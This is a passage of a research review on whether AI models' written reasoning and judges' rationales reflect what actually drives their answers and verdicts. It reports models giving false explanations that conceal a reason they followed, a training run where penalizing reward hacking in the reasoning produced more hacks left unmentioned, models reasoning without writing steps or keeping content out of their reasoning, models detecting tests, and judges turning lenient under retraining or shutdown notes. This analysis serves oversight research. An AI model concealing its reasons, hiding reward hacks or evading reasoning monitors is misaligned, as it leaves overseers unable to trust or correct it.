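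Young attributes most of the gap to the difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. A model might write that the user suggests C, work through the chemistry, and conclude that the answer is C. The patterns count this as faithful, but Claude may not, because the text presents the chemistry as the reason. For hints in which someone suggests an answer, the panel method gives a faithfulness rate of 97.3% and Claude gives 53.9%. Only the panel method found an acknowledgment in 883 cases, and only Claude did in 2.

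These results make it risky to compare rates from different papers. Chen, Benton and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while Young found a rate of 94.8%, although the two studies also used different prompts and model versions. The language models that classify the reasoning are themselves judges, and they make mistakes. Zaman and Srivastava found that their classifier agreed with their own labels only 80% of the time.

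Young's data do support the more cautious conclusion that unfaithful silence about hints isn't just a product of one strict classifier, even if its true frequency is uncertain. In 1,069 cases, about a tenth of the total, the panel method and Claude agreed that the model had not acknowledged the hint.

### Following a reason and then denying it

In the hint test, researchers put a hint in the prompt and check whether it shows up in the reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead put the hint in the reasoning itself, then asked the model to explain its answer.

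The researchers used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each request, they chose an item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein for the list of scientists. They then started the model's reasoning block with a hint, a sentence telling it to leave Einstein out. The reason given was hatred of humans in the "extreme" hint and pseudoscientific groups' misuse of Einstein's name in the "plausible" one. The model continued from this text as if it had written it. The researchers then asked why the list didn't mention Einstein.

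| Model | Kept the item, no hint | Kept it, extreme hint | Kept it, plausible hint | Disclosed extreme hint | Disclosed plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The first three columns report a strong intervention test, in which a single sentence in the reasoning block led the models to leave out an item they otherwise included more than 99% of the time. The last two columns show that the models rarely gave that sentence as the reason. Instead, they said, for example, that they had wanted a variety of fields.

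The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues report as many follow-up answers as runs with a hint, so they seem to have included runs where the model kept the item and had nothing to disclose. DeepSeek-R1 kept it in 43.6% of the runs with plausible hints. If it disclosed the hint only in the other runs, it did so in about 63% of them, not 35%. The same correction raises its rate for extreme hints only from 5% to 7%.

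The models were also much more likely to disclose a respectable reason than an ugly one. Qwen3-235B showed this most clearly. It followed the two kinds of hint about equally often but disclosed the plausible kind four times as often. Hao and colleagues found that internal activity associated with sycophancy and deception was strong while the models wrote their false explanations. This is consistent with concealment, but the correlation can't establish why the models wrote them.

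The real reason appeared in the reasoning block but not in the later explanation. For these models, a justification was a much worse guide to their real reasons than the chain of thought, even though the chain of thought was available to them when they wrote the justification.

### Reasoning without writing it down

All of these tests work best when a model needs its written reasoning. If a model has to write out a calculation to get it right, the calculation will appear in the reasoning, even if other things are missing. By late 2026, the strongest models needed to write down much less.

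The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, tracks how well people can oversee AI systems. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected. One test used mathematics problems that the model had to solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

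AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use, without such instructions. The trend isn't perfectly steady. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, pointed out in the fall that Gemini 3.1 Pro, by then an older model, still had more control over its reasoning than any then-current model.

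OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines where models get the ability to reason without writing and the ability to control what they write. The first improves when pretraining makes models better at predicting text, and some changes of architecture also help. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase the second. Developers want better prediction for its own sake, so they are unlikely to give it up to keep models reasoning in writing. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for what it wants to measure, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

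A model with either ability may still write out faithfully how it solved a problem. But researchers can no longer assume that it had to write down the important steps to reach its answer, so the text may leave some of them out.

Frontier models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. In one pre-release evaluation that 凤凰网科技 describes, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs. A model that suspects a test might acknowledge a planted hint more readily than a real influence, and the hint test would then overstate how faithful the model's reasoning is.

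### Penalizing what a model admits

Training can also make a model's reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) also applied to the written reasoning.

Cheng quotes results showing that, over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

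If the signs of hacking track the actual number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of the run there were about 126 at the end. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell from 89 to about 80. Anyone judging the run by the reasoning would therefore have thought that hacking was declining.

In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacks in the other run, although this comparison covers only two small runs.

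### From answering questions to judging

The hint test should work on judges with little change, since a label naming a professor as the author is a hint, just like a remark that a professor favors option C. Researchers have run such tests on judges, and have also cut and edited judges' reasoning. The exact rates probably won't apply to judges, because they depend heavily on the kind of hint and on the classifier.

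Judges' reasoning is probably less faithful than that of models that answer questions. Lanham and colleagues found that written reasoning had the least influence on easy questions. Many verdicts are easy in the same sense, because the judge only has to produce a letter or a number and can usually do so without reasoning first. For example, thinking barely changed the accuracy of Jayarao and colleagues' largest judge on ordinary chat pairs.

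Thinking helped the same judge a great deal on mathematics and code, so its rationales there deserve more trust, at least about the steps it had to work through. But that judge was a small model from 2025. A judge built on a model like GPT-6 Astra could probably find many of the same errors without writing anything, so fewer and fewer verdicts need written reasoning.

Judges can also defend a wrong choice more easily. A model that follows a hint to the wrong answer in chemistry usually has to make a chemistry error in its reasoning, which a careful reader can catch. But if two essays on the tram line both have merits, a judge swayed by the professor label can support either one using only true remarks, by choosing which merits to mention.

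Training may add to the problem. Rewarding a judge for giving the annotators' reasons puts pressure on what it writes, as Google's run did, though more mildly. Outcome rewards avoid this pressure, but in a study by Chen, Benton and colleagues, models trained with them still didn't mention most hints.

The short "reason" field that a reasoning judge fills in after its verdict resembles the explanations Hao and colleagues collected, which often left out a reason that was plain in the reasoning block. An auditor who wants to know what influenced the verdict should at least keep the reasoning block.

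## Do judges admit what swayed their verdicts?

The results of the hint test on judges depend on the cue. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), which introduced CALM, a benchmark of twelve judge biases, found this early on. Judges openly favored answers with citations, even when the citations were fake. They were also influenced when they were told that an answer had been revised, but their stated reasons didn't show it.

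Three research groups have since studied the problem more closely. Two counted how often judges mentioned the cue, and Tapwal and colleagues measured how the wording of the rationales changed.

### Labels for dates, sources and authors

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of questions and long answers from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. They added a sentence about each text, for example dating one to 2025 and the other to 1950. Then they swapped the two sentences and asked again, keeping the texts in the same order.

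On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of the 100 pairs when that answer was labeled 2025, and in 42 when it was labeled 1950. Its explanations never mentioned the dates and instead praised qualities such as clarity and completeness. Source labels had a similar effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62 times when it was labeled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source, and 44 times when the labels were reversed. Neither judge mentioned a label in any condition.

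*The Judge Who Never Admits*, published in February 2026 by a larger team that included the same three researchers, extended the test to six judges and to labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. These are the results for the date labels. The shift is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the judge chose the first text when it was the "new" one and when it was the "old" one:

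| Judge | Shift, ELI5 answers | Explanations that mention the date | Shift, LitBench stories | Explanations that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had by far the largest shift on stories, at 71 points, and never mentioned the dates on either dataset.

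The paper's text defines verdict shift as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, but its tables report the difference in how often the judge chose the first text. These two measures can differ widely because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the second. On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 times with the labels one way and 42 times with them swapped, so anywhere from 30 to 86 verdicts could have flipped.

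The difference is therefore a minimum, and for GPT-4o it is already high. The researchers always took the most probable next token, so chance had little effect on the verdicts. Swapping the dates changed which answer won in at least 30 of the 100 pairs, so a complete explanation of those verdicts would have mentioned the dates.

Small shifts are harder to interpret because each point is only one pair. The shifts for gender labels ranged from −6 to 4 points, and the researchers conclude that the judges were effectively insensitive to gender. But the judges could also have flipped many verdicts in both directions, and those changes would mostly cancel out in the totals.

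A date can also be relevant. A medical answer from 1950 is probably out of date, so preferring a newer one may be sensible. This weakens the claim that the judges were biased, but it doesn't justify leaving the date out of their explanations. A judge with a good reason to prefer the newer answer could have given that reason, as Gemma and Qwen often did. The date matters less for a short story, yet the labels still changed many verdicts on stories.

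The prompt did little to encourage the judges to mention the labels. It instructed them to consider "correctness and clarity" and explain their choice briefly, and they wrote about those qualities, as expected. It also asked for the verdict before the reason, so every explanation justified a verdict already given. All six judges are ordinary chat models from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show what a reasoning model would have written before deciding.

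### Mentioning a label and using it

A judge can mention a label that has little effect on its verdicts, just as it can leave out one that has a large effect. All four combinations occurred on ELI5:

| | Explanations often mention the label | Explanations never mention the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Large shift** | Qwen3-235B, dates: 32 points, mentioned in 57% | GPT-4o, dates: 30 points, 0% |
| **Little or no shift** | Qwen3-235B, ethnicity: −3 points, mentioned in 46% | GPT-4o, gender: 2 points, 0% |

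The author's ethnicity appeared in almost half of Qwen's explanations, but the ethnicity label barely changed how often Qwen chose the first answer. An auditor who read only the explanations would have worried most about ethnicity and found nothing wrong with GPT-4o.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found something similar with citations. When an answer with citations won, judges described it as better supported or easier to verify. But they sometimes also mentioned citations when they called a tie, even though the citations hadn't decided the outcome. The paper therefore distinguishes between a judge noticing a cue and using it to reach a verdict.

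Judges also mentioned the labels less often on LitBench, where the labels affected their choices more. Across all labels and judges, the average shift was about 18 points on ELI5 and 23 on LitBench, while the average share of explanations that mentioned the label fell from 10% to 2%. Qwen was the most extreme case, mentioning the author's education in 76% of its explanations on ELI5 but only 13% on LitBench, where the label shifted its choices by 74 points. This may be because a judge can find something to praise in almost any story, so it rarely needs to cite the author's education to defend its choice.

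These percentages include explanations of verdicts that the label didn't change, so they don't measure how often judges admit the label's influence. If the date labels changed GPT-4o's verdict on 30 of 100 pairs, and it mentioned the date only in those 30 explanations, it would score 30%, not 100%. This doesn't affect a score of zero, but it makes a score such as Qwen's 57% hard to interpret. The hint test on question answering avoids the problem by keeping only the cases where the answer switched.

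### Telling the judge what is at stake

Marioriyad and colleagues attached their cues to the texts. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, instead told judges what their verdicts would mean for the model under evaluation. They collected 1,520 responses to safety and quality tests, including good answers, refusals, openly harmful answers, and borderline ones that a lenient judge could excuse as informational. Three judges labeled each response safe or unsafe under four system prompts:

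- **Baseline:** "You are a helpful AI assistant."
- **Retraining:** the same, with a note that models with consistently low scores will be retrained.
- **Shutdown:** a note that such models will be taken out of service permanently.
- **Deployment:** a note that models with consistently high scores will go out to millions of users.

The researchers expected the threat of retraining or shutdown to make judges more lenient and the prospect of deployment to make them stricter. All three notes made them more lenient on average. The clearest effect was on borderline responses to HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful content:

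| Judge | Flagged as unsafe at baseline | Change with retraining note | Change with shutdown note | Change with deployment note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |

Gupta and colleagues present the 9.8-point drop as their largest, but their full results include a 12.5-point drop for DeepSeek-V3 on borderline answers to MT-Bench questions.

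DeepSeek-R1-32B is the only reasoning model of the three. The researchers searched its chain of thought for signs that it had considered the consequences, and report finding none in 4,560 reasoning traces. They conclude that inspecting a judge's chain of thought can't reveal this kind of bias.

The effect on verdicts is probably real, but smaller and less general than the paper suggests. The 9.8-point drop comes from about 15 of 150 responses. DeepSeek-R1-32B ran at a temperature of 0.6, so it picked its words partly at random, and it judged each response only once under each prompt. Some of those verdicts would have changed on a second run of the same prompt. Picking out one of the largest of many noisy differences also tends to exaggerate the effect.

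The main significance test has a similar problem. Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 combinations of judge, dataset, response type and note moved in the lenient direction, but they counted combinations with no change as lenient. Their tables show 46 that became more lenient, 10 that didn't change and 16 that became stricter. A split of 46 to 16 would still be unlikely by chance if the combinations were independent, but they aren't, because all three notes are compared with the same baseline run. If a judge happened to flag a few extra responses in that run, all three notes would seem to make it more lenient.

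The results differ by dataset. On HarmBench, 30 combinations became more lenient and 3 became stricter. On WildGuard, a set of adversarial requests, 16 became more lenient and 13 became stricter, so there is little sign of a general tendency. The most convincing figures are the nine in the table above, which are all negative and include two judges that ran without random sampling.

Even there, the cause is uncertain, because the notes also tell the judge that it is taking part in a safety audit or a similar evaluation, and the experiment has no neutral note for comparison. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) shows why one is needed. It tested models that return a probability for each option without writing any text. Notes saying that an assistant was, for example, female or a refugee changed no more verdicts than a note calling it a software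 engineer. The small effect seemed to come from adding any note at all.

### A search that found nothing

The finding of zero mentions is also less convincing than it looks. Gupta and colleagues ran a keyword search and counted any match in a trace as a mention. Their list includes "retrain" and "decommission", but also ordinary words such as "production", "consequence" and "permanently". A judge that reasons about thousands of responses, many of them on drugs, weapons or dangerous chemicals, should use some of these words for reasons unrelated to the note.

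Keyword searches usually produce false positives. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared a keyword detector with human labels of whether 50 reasoning traces acknowledged a bias. The detector was wrong on five, each time flagging an acknowledgment that wasn't there. A result of zero in 4,560 traces, without even a false positive, could mean that the search failed or didn't cover the full reasoning text. The judgments for this judge in the paper's results tables also add up to only about 3,460.

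If DeepSeek-R1-32B really never mentioned the consequences in its chain of thought, it would be disclosing what influenced it much less often than reasoning models do in most hint tests. Reading a random sample of the traces would be a simple way to check.

### Five ways to label two summaries

Tapwal and colleagues tested their cue-invariance conditions on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The judges compared pairs of summaries, and in most of the experiments the same language model had written both, so they were about equally good. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

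The labels said that one summary came from a language model ("LLM") and the other from older machine-learning software ("TradML"). There were five conditions:

| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | Summary 1 labeled "LLM", summary 2 labeled "TradML" |
| Flip | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | Credible-looking badges that carry no information |
| Reveal-after | Swapped labels first, then the original ones, with a chance to revise |

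When both summaries came from the same language model, even the "truth" labels were partly false. The test still works because it depends only on changing the labels while keeping the texts the same.

The main metric measures how much of the change in verdicts went toward the side that the label favors. Let F be the increase in verdicts for that side compared with the blind condition, O the increase for the other side, and T the increase in ties, with any decrease counted as zero. Then

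$$\text{label anchoring} = \frac{F}{F + O + T}$$

This ratio doesn't measure the size of the change. With one of the procedures described below, Qwen2.5-7B moved 1.0 percentage point toward the favored side and 0.3 points toward the other, which gives 1.0 / 1.3 = 0.77. With the ordinary prompt, it moved 29 points toward the favored side and scored 1.00. A judge that never declares a tie can only score 0 or 1, because every verdict that leaves one side must go to the other. Such a judge would score 1.00 even if only one verdict in 1,000 changed in the label's favor.

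The raw counts are easier to interpret. With the ordinary prompt, the judges chose summary 1 this many times out of 1,000:

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Adding labels changed hundreds of verdicts, and every judge was affected. But the judges weren't simply preferring the summary labeled "LLM", because they kept choosing summary 1 when the labels were swapped. Perhaps these small judges default to the number 1 when the prompt becomes more complicated.

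The labels also had almost no effect when the two summaries were identical. In that test, the judges declared a tie in 976 to 987 of 1,000 cases.

### How the explanations changed

Tapwal and colleagues turned each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared embeddings across conditions. They didn't count how often judges mentioned the labels. To separate changes in the explanation from changes in the verdict, they used only cases where the verdict had stayed the same.

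One measure is the distance between the explanation with labels and the explanation without them:

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(x, y)}{2}$$

The distance is 0 if the embeddings x and y point the same way, 0.5 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are opposite. The researchers report averages of 0.75 to 0.81, and infer that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations. But a distance of 0.78 means a cosine of −0.56, which would make the two explanations closer to opposite than to unrelated. That is implausible for two short comments on the same pair of summaries. The reported figures may measure something else, such as the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount.

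The other measure scores an explanation 1 if its embedding is closer to a description of the favored label and 0 if it is closer to a description of the other label. An explanation unrelated to either label could score 0 or 1, so an average near 0.5 would be unremarkable. The highest average was about 0.43, for Mistral-7B. The paper calls this strong alignment with the label, but without the same figure for the blind condition, this average is not evidence that the labels affected what the judges wrote.

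The experiment therefore shows that labels can change a small judge model's choice between two equally good texts, but not how well the model's explanation reflected the labels' influence.

### Proof before preference

Tapwal and colleagues also tested whether a stricter procedure would make judges less sensitive to labels. They compared three:

- **Baseline:** the judge gives a verdict and a brief explanation.
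- **Criterion-guided:** the prompt adds four criteria to consider: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- **Proof before preference:** the staged procedure in which the judge locks its notes and supporting quotations before it scores the summaries.

Proof before preference is meant to keep a judge from tailoring its evidence to its verdict by having it record the evidence first. To reward a summary for accuracy, the judge needs a passage in its notes that shows the summary is accurate.

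In the reveal-after condition, judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time with the baseline and criterion-guided procedures, but only 5% to 22% of the time with the proof-before-preference procedure.

Part of this difference follows from the design. A judge whose notes are already final when it sees the original labels has little left to revise. Proof before preference also led to ties in 82% to 94% of blind comparisons, and a judge that nearly always gives a tie can't shift much toward either side. Ties were the right verdict for most of these pairs, which counts in the procedure's favor, but the experiment doesn't show whether judges using it would still detect a real difference in quality.

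The high revision rates of the other procedures are also puzzling. With the baseline prompt, Mistral-7B chose summary 1 every time under both the swapped and the original labels. Yet when it was shown the swapped labels and then the original ones, it changed 76% of its verdicts. It can't have been switching to the verdict it normally gives under the original labels, because it had already given that verdict. More likely, the correction itself prompted the change, much as chatbots often change their answers when a user questions them.

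### Length and a confident tone

In another test, the researchers made one summary longer by adding redundant text, or rewrote it in a more assertive tone without changing the facts. Here the criterion-guided judges did worst:

| Procedure | Shift toward longer summary | Shift toward more assertive summary | Explanations that reflect the added length | Explanations that reflect the assertive tone |
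|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4–11 points | 4–11 points | 30–55% | 48–67% |
| Criterion-guided | 9–14 points | 8–14 points | 48–70% | 50–70% |
| Proof before preference | 0–2 points | 0–2 points | 15–26% | 18–26% |

Tapwal and colleagues emphasize the ratio, which for longer summaries ranged across the five judges from 0.90 to 0.97 with criteria and from 0.35 to 0.70 without. The shifts differ much less between the two conditions, and their ranges overlap. The paper reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds, so the difference between baseline and criterion-guided judging could be small.

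This isn't good evidence that reasoning makes judges easier to sway. The printed criterion-guided prompt asks for the verdict first, so it doesn't make the judge reason before deciding. A judge told to consider completeness may give more credit to a longer text, and one told to consider fluency may favor a confident one.

The last two columns describe an influence that a count of mentions would miss. A judge swayed by length may write that the longer summary is more "detailed", and one swayed by tone may call the confident summary more "precise". The cue then appears in the explanation as a merit of the text. A reader can catch this only by checking the summaries themselves, for example to see whether the longer one contains more information.

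### Judges from 2026

The judges in these three research programs were already old or small by late 2026. Newer judges resist some of the same cues. Lukassen and colleagues ran nine of CALM's bias tests, along with some of their own, on five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also sent each original prompt twice, which let them subtract the changes that happen by chance:

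$$\text{excess} = \text{verdicts changed by the cue} - \text{verdicts changed by repeating the prompt}$$

Both terms are percentages. The correction can be large, since Qwen3.8-27B changed about 9% of its verdicts on one of the two datasets when given the same prompt again.

After this correction, swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6% of verdicts for the 2026 models, compared with 37% and 21% for two models from CALM's original tests. The newer judges also showed no clear bias toward an answer that most people supposedly preferred or that a famous model had supposedly written. But an emotional tone still changed many of their verdicts, and adding an invented citation to the better answer often turned them against it. (Some of the citations were implausible, so this may have been good judgment.)

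These judges wrote explanations before giving their verdicts, so the explanations could be used to test whether a chain of thought mentions such influences, but Lukassen and colleagues analyzed only the verdicts.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what newer judges write. Its judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, and could use tools to inspect the result. The researchers took the majority of three verdicts on each task, then added a note falsely saying that a domain expert had reached the opposite conclusion, and took the majority of three more. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

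In one task, an agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there, then wrote that it would "reconcile" this with the expert's claim. It failed the agent, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." The judge named the cue and said that it outweighed the evidence, so the rationale is probably faithful even though the verdict is wrong.

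In another case, the judge was less open about what influenced it. An agent had to write three different macros for a text editor, and the judge confirmed that it had met every stated requirement. In the text it wrote while investigating, the judge guessed that the earlier reviewer had objected to two of the macros as trivial. It then lowered its score from 100 to 88. The published part of its final explanation says that the macros don't meet the "spirit" of the task, but doesn't mention the reviewer.

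Brown and colleagues had three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, classify the wrong verdicts. In 67% of Sonnet's and 75% of Opus's, the judge had investigated properly, reached the right conclusion in its own words, and then reversed itself to agree with the note. Brown and colleagues don't report how often the judges cited the expert's opinion as their reason, so the two examples show that judges defer both with and without saying so, but not which is more common.

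An expert's opinion also differs from a date label on a story, because a judge that doesn't know the expert's note is false can reasonably take it into account. That may be why some judges admitted its influence so readily. After the researchers added a line asking the judge not to defer, the note still overturned 5% of Sonnet's correct verdicts, down from 18%. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a similar result, in which judges moved toward earlier scores even when told to disregard them. It also cites an exception, in which judges often ignore a wrong reference answer.

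### Justifications and chains of thought

The evidence about justifications is fairly strong for ordinary chat models from 2024 and 2025. Simple labels changed many of their verdicts, and most of these judges almost never mentioned the labels afterward. The explanations are short and the labels are easy to recognize, so finding mentions doesn't require a sensitive detector. Hao and colleagues similarly found that models rarely disclosed the real reason for an answer when asked about it later. A justification that doesn't mention a label is therefore little evidence that the label had no effect.

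Much less is known about what judges admit in a chain of thought. The only count, by Gupta and colleagues, covers one 32-billion-parameter model and relies on a keyword search that may have failed. Examples from Brown and colleagues show that newer judges sometimes name an influence before they decide. On multiple-choice questions, reasoning models mentioned hints in between a quarter and nearly all cases, depending on the model and who did the counting. There is no good reason to assume that judges are at either extreme.

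A better experiment would combine the strengths of these studies by using a current reasoning model as the judge, swapping the labels on fixed texts, and repeating the unchanged prompts to measure how often verdicts change by chance. For the verdicts that the labels had changed, people would then check both the reasoning block and the final explanation for any mention of the label. Comparing the two texts for the same verdict would show how much an auditor misses by reading only the explanation.

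## Does the written reasoning determine the verdict?

Counting how often judges mention a label shows what they leave out of their reasoning, but not whether they relied on what they wrote. To test that, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the verdict changes. Very few have tried this with judges. More have looked for the verdict in a judge's internal activity, but mostly in judges that answered without writing out any reasoning first.

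### Changing the reasoning

The intervention test described earlier also works on judges. Researchers can cut a judge's reasoning short, replace an argument for essay A with one for essay B, or resample the reasoning by having the judge reason about the same case many times and counting how often the verdict differs.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* uses a cruder method, forbidding reasoning altogether, but this also changes the prompt. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) recommend resampling the chain of thought in *Thought Branches*, because a model could have written many different chains and any single one is a poor guide to what caused the answer.

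A large effect on the verdict wouldn't show that the stated reasons are the real ones, because the professor label in the tram example can change what the judge writes. Replacing praise of A with praise of B lowers A's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.1 with or without the label, so the test doesn't detect the label's influence.

Moving reasoning between prompts would catch it. Researchers could collect texts that the judge wrote with the label in view, paste them into a prompt without the label, and do the same in the other direction. With the numbers from the tram example, A would win this often:

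| Label in the prompt? | Reasoning written with the label in view? | If the label changes the reasoning | If the label acts only on the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| No | Yes | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The last two rows show how the label affects the verdict. In tasks other than judging, Macar and colleagues found that a hint the model never mentions can affect its answer through the written reasoning. The hint gradually shifted the reasoning, and its influence persisted after they removed the hint. No comparable experiment on judges seems to exist.

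### Resampling a safety judge

The most direct test on a judge comes from *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), which studied guardrails, judges that screen requests and responses for harmful content. When a guardrail that reasons before giving a verdict generated its reasoning again, its majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. Na concludes that the guardrail had effectively decided before it reasoned.

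The low rate doesn't establish this by itself, because sound reasoning should also reach the same verdict every time. A judge that correctly adds up the prices of ten books will get $280 in every run, but it may still need to write out the addition to get there. A majority vote also hides disagreement between single runs. If each run had an 80% chance of ending in "harmful", the majority of five runs would be "harmful" 94% of the time.

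Na's other evidence makes early commitment more likely. Na trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter model on about 127,000 examples, once to write reasoning and then the labels, and once to write only the labels. The average F1 score was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. A classifier a third of that size, which writes no text, scored 82.90. The task evidently didn't require written reasoning, though a guardrail may still use reasoning it doesn't need.

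Na also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). Na trained it to recognize the verdict from the activations just before the guardrail gave its verdict. When applied to activations near the start of the reasoning, the probe gave almost the same result with almost the same confidence. But a model that has just read a request for help with a poisoning probably represents the request as harmful whether or not it has settled on a verdict. The probe may have detected that representation rather than a verdict.

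*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) also held the base model and training data fixed, but found that guardrails did better when they reasoned, especially on harder benchmarks such as XSTest-Response and OpenAI Moderation. Na's tests included both of these benchmarks, so their difficulty can't fully explain why the two studies disagree. The studies also used different base models and took their example reasoning from different sources. The reasoning that *Safety Through Reasoning* took from DeepSeek-R1 may have been more useful.

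*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes guardrails that label a request safe after identifying it as harmful in their reasoning, or label it unsafe after arguing that it is harmless. Both errors occurred in a model with ordinary training on reasoning. Because the written reasoning supported the opposite label, something else must have influenced the label given.

Wang, Chu and colleagues made such contradictions rarer. They showed a teacher model the correct label, had it write rationales, and trained the guardrail only on rationales that applied the policy properly and supported the label. This probably makes the label depend more on the text. But a guardrail can also learn to avoid contradictions by fitting its argument to a label it has already chosen, and readers then lose a visible warning that the reasoning might not determine the verdict.

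### When the verdict copies the prose

*Cherry-pick Override* (June 2026), which studies judges that pick a side when the evidence conflicts, has the clearest evidence of how closely a verdict follows the text before it. Its judges check factual claims against evidence and can answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is insufficient. One claim is that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refutes this for healthy people, but not for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges read both parts and answered "refutes", with an average stated confidence of 0.96.

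If the judge had been close to giving "conflicting" instead of "refutes", the probabilities of the verdict token might show it. The researcher checked 279 answers from gpt-oss-120b, and the printed verdict never had a probability below 0.99998. In 57 of these answers, the model chose one side although the evidence was labeled conflicting in the dataset. "Conflicting" wasn't among the twenty most likely tokens in any of those 57.

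The output format puts the reasoning field before the verdict field, so the verdict token only repeats a conclusion the model has already written. Explanations narrow the range of judges' scores, and this is the extreme form of that effect.

The verdict token therefore seems to depend on the written reasoning. However, a judge model that had decided from the evidence alone might be just as certain, so a strict test would replace the reasoning and check whether the verdict changes to match. Even if the verdict does depend on the reasoning, the reasoning may not give the real grounds for it. If a label made the model argue for "refutes", the verdict would match that argument just as reliably, even though the label was the real cause.

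*Cherry-pick Override* also includes an experiment that changes what the judge has in front of it when it decides. Four judges first listed the evidence for and against each claim, without seeing the possible verdicts. They then gave a verdict with their own list in the prompt. These are the results on about 150 claims with conflicting evidence:

| Judge | Picked a side, ordinary prompt | Picked a side after listing the evidence | Own list included opposing evidence |
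|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 18.0% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.2% | 22.1% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3% | 38.9% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.6% | 25.0% | 13 of 37 |

The last column counts only the claims on which the judge still picked a side after writing its list. Three of the four judges picked a side less often after writing the list, so what a judge has written can influence its verdict. The effect wasn't always an improvement, since GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on 17 fewer claims but also wrongly answered "conflicting" on 11 more claims whose evidence pointed one way.

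The list also often failed to determine the verdict. When GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 picked a side on a claim, they had listed opposing evidence about two thirds of the time. That may sometimes have been reasonable, since a judge can list a weak objection and rightly give it little weight. The dataset's labels are also uncertain. When two people reviewed 20 of the claims, one thought the conflict should stand for three of them and the other for two, with no overlap.

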